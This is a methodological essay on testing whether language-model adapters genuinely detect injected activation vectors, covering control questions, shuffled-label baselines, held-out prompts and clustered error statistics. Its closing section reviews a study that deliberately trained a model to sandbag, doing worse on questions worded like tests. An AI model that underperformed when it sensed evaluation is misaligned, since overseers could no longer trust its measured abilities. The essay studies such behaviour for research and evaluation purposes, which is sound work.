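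A baseline that uses the adapter's own prompts can also badly understate what the model could do before training, because detection depends on the prompt. Macar and colleagues found that demanding a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in Qwen3-235B. None of seven untrained models detected more than 8.1% of injections with the prompts Fonseca Rivera and Africa used, and Gemma produced more false alarms than detections with those Thompson and colleagues used.

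Macar and colleagues also trained a single constant vector, added at one layer, on 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and caused no false alarms. Because the vector was the same for every input, the frozen model must have distinguished injected activations from clean ones. This makes it more plausible that the adapter of Thompson and colleagues mainly brought out an existing ability. The result doesn't settle what that ability is, and Singh and colleagues point out that it also fits a simple anomaly detector.

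### Shuffled labels

An untrained model differs from a trained one in many ways, including its familiarity with the answer format. A closer comparison is a second adapter trained with the same prompts, injections and settings, but with the correct answers randomly shuffled among the examples. As in the mT5 experiment, this adapter can learn only which answers are permitted. Hewitt and Liang proposed similar control tasks in 2019 for probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. The labels in a control task are random, so a probe that does well on them must have memorised them, and its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the activations.

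*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes such a pair of adapters. One learned to associate a direction in the activations with correct answers and the opposite direction with incorrect ones. The other, a control, was trained with the signs shuffled. Adding the direction changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points with the first adapter and −1.1 with the control, a difference well within the error. Ordinary accuracy fell by 9.4 points with the first adapter and 7.2 with the control. Without the control, a researcher might have attributed the whole loss to the trained association, when most of it came from fine-tuning itself.

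Macar and colleagues used shuffled labels to study where the untrained ability comes from. They took an intermediate version of the OLMo 32B model and trained it on 5,000 pairs of answers to general requests, so that it came to prefer the better answer in each pair. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points:

| Training | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
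| Before this training | −11.5 |
| Correct preferences | +14.4 |
| Shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Reversed preferences | −21.8 |

Only the correct preferences produced real discrimination, but the shuffled ones also raised the score by 12 points, almost half of the total 26-point improvement. Someone who compared only the model before and after training would have attributed all 26 points to the content of the preferences.

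In a balanced detection task, an adapter trained on correct labels can beat one trained on shuffled labels by learning a response bias. If "yes" always means a detection in the study, the correct labels reward saying "yes" whenever the activations are disturbed. The shuffled labels do not reward this rule, so the shuffled-label adapter cannot learn it. To control for the bias, the researcher would have to train a third adapter on the bias itself and give it the same control questions as the adapter trained on correct labels.

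### A second model that has only the text

Some claims about introspection concern facts that an outsider might guess, such as how a model would answer a given question. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider can. They trained a model M1 to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether a number it would give is even, and trained another model M2 on the same facts about M1. If M1 predicts its own behaviour better than M2 does, M1 presumably has information that was not in the training examples.

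When M1 was Llama 3.1 70B and M2 was GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, M1 was 17 points more accurate at predicting M1's behaviour. Binder and colleagues also compared each model with a rule that always guesses the most common answer, because a model that gives even numbers 80% of the time is easy to predict. They then trained M1 further to change its behaviour, and its predictions about itself changed to match.

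Their split of the data has the same weakness as the injection study's. They held out whole datasets but tested the same behavioural properties they had used in training, such as the second character of an answer. M1's advantage did not extend to longer outputs or related tasks involving self-knowledge.

Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which Binder and colleagues partly anticipated. M1 could make its prediction by running the computation that would produce its answer and reading off the property, without monitoring its internal states. They also argue that a model may work better with its own representations than another model does. An advantage over M2 shows that M1 has access to something M2 lacks, but not that M1 has a separate capacity for observing itself.

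The second system can be a simple probe instead of a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which a model reads example sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then predicts the label of a new sentence. A probe given only the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them, did about as well as the model. In a related experiment on conflicting beliefs, Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of labels with 48% accuracy, while a text-based probe reached 57%.

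Another control used labels that depended on the model's activations but no longer on the meaning of the sentences. With these labels, the accuracy of two Llama models fell close to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. The control rules out meaning as an explanation for success. The models' failure is weaker evidence against introspection, because an arbitrary direction in the activations may be hard to learn from a few examples even for a system that has access to it.

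For the injection study, this baseline adds little, because the balanced prompts already exclude any rule based on the text alone.

### Measures taken from representations

All the controls so far depend on answers. A researcher can also look for a shortcut in the activations, which might reveal it before it causes errors. Divyajot Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tested such a measure on two models with about a billion weights each. One probe learned to predict the correct label from the activations, and another learned to predict whether the shortcut cue was present. The measure is

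|cos(w_c, w_s)|

where w_c and w_s are the directions that the two probes use. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they coincide.

In one experiment, the models classified sentences from film reviews, with negative training sentences written in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the examples followed this pattern, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on normally written sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and the measure was high. In another experiment, "Speaker 1:" preceded positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" preceded negative ones. With the larger training set, the measure was below 0.01 for both models, but accuracy was still 14.0 points lower for Llama and 11.5 points lower for Gemma when the speaker labels were missing.

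Low alignment between a cue and the correct label is not evidence that an adapter avoids the shortcut. A model can base its answer on the sum of the two signals even if their directions are at right angles, in which case the cue still affects the answer. Divyajot Singh treats the speaker labels as a case of mild harm, in which a training penalty on the alignment would not help. For the other cues, the penalty raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four comparisons. Identical gains would be a remarkable coincidence, so the result needs independent replication.

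Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than measuring them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that their adapter turns different concept vectors towards one common direction as they pass through the layers of Gemma 2 9B. When they added the predicted result of this turn directly at the last layer, the probability of reporting a detection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a normal injection. Adding the original concept vector there gave only 0.326, and noise gave 0.309. This shows that the common direction drives the answer, but it could be a direction for "yes". To find out, researchers would have to add it while the model answers unrelated questions.

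Macar and colleagues tested whether a concept triggers detection merely because its vector has a component towards an affirmative answer. If detection required w · v to exceed some positive threshold, v and −v could never both trigger it. They took pairs of easily detected concepts, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both. A single direction for "yes" can't explain this, although a rule that responds to the size of a disturbance could. A bias also remains possible because many of the gates are active around negative answers in general. An injection that switches off a default "no" might do so for other questions too, so control questions are still needed.

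An adapter that detects injections only when asked with its training prompts could pass most of the controls in the table if the researcher reuses those prompts in the detection trials. The exceptions are reversed questions and new answer codes, which change the wording.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What could still produce a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious factual questions during an injection | A strong push towards "yes" on every question | A push too weak to change confident answers, or "yes" only to questions about internal states |
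| Control questions close to the detection prompt | "Yes" to any question about unusual states | Detection that depends on familiar wording |
| Random vectors of equal length | A response to any disturbance | A detector tuned to vectors like those in training |
| Misleading text without an injection | A response to anything odd in the input | A response to any disturbance of the activations |
| Naming the concept | A bias towards "yes" | Repeating the word that the vector favours |
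| Reversed detection questions, with reversed factual questions | A bias towards "yes", or a loss of certainty | A response to any disturbance |
| Locating the injection | A preference for any particular answer | Attention drawn to unusual tokens |
| The untrained model, under several prompts | That training created the ability | A bias that training added to an existing ability |
| An adapter trained on shuffled labels | Effects of the answer format or of fine-tuning as such | Any shortcut that the correct labels reward |
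| A second model with only the text | Answers that an outsider could infer | Any rule that uses the injected vector |
| Alignment of probe directions | None reliably | A shortcut at right angles to the correct label |

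## How many prompts should be held out, and how should results be reported?

Testing for dependence on familiar wording requires new prompts, but a few may not be enough, however many trials the researcher runs on each.

### Many trials on few prompts

Suppose a researcher injects ten nouns under each of ten new prompts. That makes 100 trials, but trials with the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, because a confusing instruction affects all ten of them. Statisticians express the resulting loss of information as

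design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per prompt and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same prompt. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would measure the average score equally well. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 100 trials are worth about 27. The same 100 trials are worth more when they cover more prompts:

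| Prompts | Trials on each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 4 | 25 | 8.2 | 12 |

With ten prompts and this correlation, even a million trials would be worth only 33 independent trials. Repeating clean trials adds nothing if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because ρ is then 1. Running one trial per prompt is the most efficient way to measure the average, but it can't show whether a failure came from the prompt or the noun, so it is useful to run a few injection trials on each prompt.

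Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a related correction for tests of language models whose questions come in groups:

SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_ic is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. The sum is positive when questions in the same group tend to be above or below average together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered error of 1.34 points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.44. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. The ratio of the two MGSM figures corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic for closely related questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger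 than the ordinary one.

### Words, templates and prompts as samples

Psychologists had the same problem with words. An experimenter might compare how fast people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Testing more people gives a more precise result for those 40 words but leaves the uncertainty about other nouns and verbs unchanged. In 1973, Herbert Clark made the problem widely known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which means treating the words in an experiment as if they were the only ones of interest. According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman had already raised it in 1964. The simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) showed that one proposed safeguard against this error could still produce more false positives than intended.

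In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) applied Clark's argument to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems. Its creators had tested 25 models, found lower accuracy on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, treating the 100 problem templates, not the 5,000 variants, as the independent units. Only eight models showed a significant change, and for five of those the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. The 5,000 variants had made the evidence look stronger than it was, although the other models may also have been affected, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small drop.

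Treating prompts as fixed is sometimes appropriate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider population they represent. The first is enough for a researcher who will only ever use ten particular prompts, but a claim that an adapter can detect injections in general requires the second.

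How much this matters depends on how much scores vary between prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the variance of an average score. With one model at fixed settings, and leaving out random noise, its main terms are

σ_c²/N + σ_p²/V + σ_cp²/(NV)

Here N is the number of content items, V is the number of prompts, and the three variances come from content, prompts and their interaction. Only adding prompts can reduce the middle term. If accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, ten prompts leave a standard error of at least 3.2 points, no matter how many nouns the researcher tests.

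Messing's own data suggest that this term can be small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. But *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) reports a much larger effect in personality questionnaires given to 13 small models. In most configurations, changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning shifted the answers more than the persona did.

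Neither result measures how much the scores of an adapter trained on a narrow set of prompts would vary from prompt to prompt. Messing recommends a small pilot study to estimate this variation, but an estimate from only four prompts can be badly misleading. If prompt scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

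### What a perfect record can show

When every trial succeeds, Miller's formula gives no useful error bar, because every score equals the average and the clustered standard error is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against error bars that rely on large-sample approximations when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and a test with ten prompts has far fewer.

An exact calculation is simple. Suppose the adapter fails on a share f of all the prompts a researcher might have written. The chance that n independently drawn prompts all pass is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the share that fail:

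f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| New prompts, all passed | Upper limit on the share that fail |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one prompt fails, the researcher needs considerably more prompts, 93 in total, to get the limit down to 5%. The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as a pass, for example at least nine correct answers in ten trials.

Testing on reused training prompts gives no such limit for new prompts, because the reused prompts are not a sample of new ones. Thompson and colleagues drew their ten test prompts at random from the 400 used in training. The adapter's perfect score on them is therefore evidence about the rest of the 400, but not about prompts outside that set. Testing on new prompts has a milder version of this problem. If GPT-5.4 writes all 59, the limit applies to the kind of prompt GPT-5.4 writes, which may differ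 from what people would ask.

### Keeping related prompts together

If a paraphrase of a training prompt ends up in the test set, the test may measure little more than memory of the original, even though the paraphrase's exact text never occurred in training. Researchers therefore have to group related prompts before splitting the data, and keep each group in a single split. Paraphrases of one sentence belong in the same group, as do prompts made from the same template.

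Prompts built from parts need more care because each one belongs to several groups. In the injection study, holding out random pairings of explanations and instructions would still test the adapter on wording used in training, so the explanations and instructions themselves have to be split. The naming prompts use the same explanations, so an adapter trained on both tasks must not be trained on a held-out explanation in either.

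Suppose the researcher holds out four of the 20 explanations and four of the 20 instructions. Sixteen of each remain, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 training prompts. Another 128 prompts are partly new, and 16 are wholly new. The last column contains invented detection rates, all for new nouns:

| Explanation | Instruction | Number of prompts | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 256 | 100% |
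| New | Familiar | 64 | 99% |
| Familiar | New | 64 | 81% |
| New | New | 16 | 80% |

In this example, the partly new prompts show that the adapter works on new explanations but not on new instructions, perhaps because it memorised which answer word goes with which instruction. But an average of 81% over four instructions could mean that the adapter does somewhat worse on all of them, or that it scores 100% on three and 25% on the fourth, so the researcher needs to look at each instruction separately.

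The 16 wholly new prompts are not 16 independent draws, because each new explanation and each new instruction occurs in four of them. One badly written instruction would spoil four prompts. The variance of their average score is

σ_E²/4 + σ_I²/4 + σ_EI²/16

where the three variances come from explanations, instructions and particular combinations of the two. If all three are equal, the 16 prompts are worth about five independent ones. If only the instructions matter, they are worth four, and a perfect record would put the upper limit on failures at 53%, not the 17% that 16 independent prompts would give. To get 59 independent prompts, the researcher would have to write 59 new explanations and 59 new instructions and use each of them once.

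New prompts can also be harder for reasons other than being new. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants in GSM-Symbolic contained larger numbers than the original problems. After they controlled for this, half of the remaining significant effects disappeared. A researcher can control for difficulty by training five adapters, each with a different fifth of the explanations and instructions held out. Each explanation and instruction is then held out from one adapter and used to train the other four.

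This arrangement gives 80 prompts that are each wholly new to one adapter and wholly familiar to the other four. Comparing scores on the same prompt in the two situations removes differences in difficulty between prompts. This pairing also reduces noise, as Miller points out for comparisons between models. If the paired scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. The result describes the training procedure, but not any one of the five adapters.

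### A protocol for testing and reporting

The researcher needs two separate sets of new prompts, one for choosing the checkpoint and one for the final test. Taking four explanations and four instructions for each set would leave only 12 × 12 = 144 prompts for training. That could make the adapter itself less general. Writing additional prompts is better than giving up training prompts. A workable procedure would be:

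1. Before training, write the prompts, group them by component, and assign whole groups to training, checkpoint selection or the final test. Decide what counts as a pass.
2. Train several adapters with different random seeds. At every evaluation, record the training loss, the validation loss on familiar prompts and the accuracy on the selection prompts. Let some runs continue beyond the point where early stopping would have ended them.
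3. Use the selection prompts to choose the checkpoint and any other settings, such as the rank.
4. Run the final test once, together with the control questions and the untrained model.
5. Report a separate score for each combination of familiar or new content and familiar or new prompts. Next to each score, give the number of prompts, the number of separately written components and the number of trials.
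6. Publish the results for every prompt and every seed.

The report should state the number of components, because a reader could otherwise mistake 400 pairings for 400 separately written prompts. Miller recommends giving the number of groups beside the number of questions for the same reason. The scores for each prompt let readers calculate the design effect and see whether one instruction caused most of the errors.

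Chance, as well as wording, can cause scores to differ between prompts. If the true accuracy is 80% on every prompt and each has ten independent trials, chance alone gives the prompt scores a standard deviation of almost 13 points. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of a similar mistake in studies that generate one answer per prompt and attribute every difference to the prompt. For one-word answers, researchers can reduce this noise by recording the probability of the correct word instead of sampling an answer, as Miller suggests.

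Seeds also have to remain separate in the results. Testing five adapters on the same 16 prompts gives 80 scores, but these still cover only four new explanations and four new instructions. For data in which several factors overlap, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides code for a model with separate random effects for prompts and experimental sessions. A researcher could adapt it to prompts, nouns and seeds, but no model can estimate the variation between prompts well from only a few of them.

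Full training curves matter because an average can hide when each run changed. Thompson and colleagues ran each detection rank twice, once with injection during generation and once without, and plotted the average of the two runs, with shading from the minimum to the maximum. The shading shows how far apart the runs were, but not whether a gap came from the different settings or from chance. Plotting the runs separately, with the stopping point and chosen checkpoint marked on each, would have shown when each one changed.

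### The costs

The additional tests take little compute. In one audit of a model with two billion weights, running 1,200 test inputs took about 90 seconds on a single graphics processor. A model with 27 billion weights would need more time, but testing it would still take little compute compared with training. The additional training runs need more compute than the tests, since five seeds mean five runs. The injection adapters all stopped within one epoch, which keeps these runs fairly short, although letting them continue would take more compute.

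Spending the whole budget on prompts can waste it when wording matters little. On MMLU, most of the variance came from the questions, so Messing's procedure added questions first and added prompts only after using every available question. At larger budgets, this roughly halved the error compared with adding questions alone. A detection study differs because its prompts have been tested less than its nouns. Thompson and colleagues already had 50 test nouns but no new prompts, so the first new prompts would have added more information than another 50 nouns.

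Writing good prompts is probably the hardest part. Among 59 new prompts, a few may be ambiguous, and an adapter that gets those wrong has not necessarily overfitted. If the researcher removes faulty prompts after seeing the results, the bound no longer holds, because prompts the adapter got wrong are more likely to look faulty. Someone who does not know the results should check the prompts first. Software can do much of the statistical work. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors from a table of individual test items.

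Researchers who cannot get 59 independent prompts can still learn a lot from ten. An adapter that depends heavily on familiar wording would probably fail on several of them. If it fails on half of all new prompts, the chance that it passes ten in a row is less than one in a thousand. A ten-prompt test is therefore good at detecting severe dependence on the training wording, but it can't reliably rule out a failure rate of one prompt in ten.

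### Acceptance Cards

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, propose a formal standard for a neighbouring problem. They fine-tuned a model to do worse on questions worded like a test than on the same questions worded like ordinary use, a behaviour called sandbagging. A training method meant to prevent this should reduce the gap between the two accuracies. Their standard accepts such a claim only if the method passes four gates:

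- The reduction is statistically reliable on 48 held-out questions, each with 20 prompt templates.
- It also appears on 300 questions from subjects absent from training.
- The change in the model's weights fits the mechanism that the method's developers claim.
- The method achieves a comparable reduction on a second task.

The first gate catches noise from templates, as Konrad and colleagues say, but only in a limited sense. The calculation draws 5,000 random samples of the 48 questions, keeping each question together with all its templates, so answers to one question under different templates don't count as independent evidence. For one method, this grouping widened the confidence interval from 10.4 to 22.7 percentage points, enough to change some verdicts. But every sample contains the same 20 templates, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about other templates. To include it, the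 researchers would have to sample templates as well as questions.

The second gate requires new subjects but not new templates, so a method could pass both gates and still depend on familiar wording. In one run, the gap fell to zero on the training data but remained 37.7 points on the held-out questions. Konrad and colleagues say training had closed the gap on the training templates, but the comparison does not separate the effect of new wording from that of new questions.

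*Acceptance Cards* applied its standard to 46 cases, including baselines, and none passed all four gates. Most cases lack at least one test, and only one method, SafeLoRA, has a score for all four, so this result is weaker evidence against the methods than it may appear. The paper reports 15 cases with a result for the first gate in one place and 14 in another.

The method that came closest to meeting the standard reduced the gap by 15.6 points on the original questions but by only 5.2 points on the new subjects, short of the required 7.4. Konrad and colleagues interpret the difference as a failure to generalise, but the two estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance. The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 11.9 points. The standard requires researchers to report this drop but does not count it as a failure.

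Requiring methods to pass every gate also means rejecting some good ones. If a sound method had a 90% chance of passing each gate, and the results were independent, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. The thresholds also need a clearer justification. Konrad and colleagues say they did not fit the third gate's threshold to the audit's results, but they also say it lies halfway between the two groups of values they observed.

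The most useful part of *Acceptance Cards* for adapter research is the card, a form with a field for each test that stays visibly empty if nobody ran the test. The paper was under review at the NeurIPS conference in May 2026 and tests its standard mainly on one small model, so its thresholds are not yet ready for general use. A card for detection adapters would need a field for a test on wholly new prompts, including the number of separately written components.
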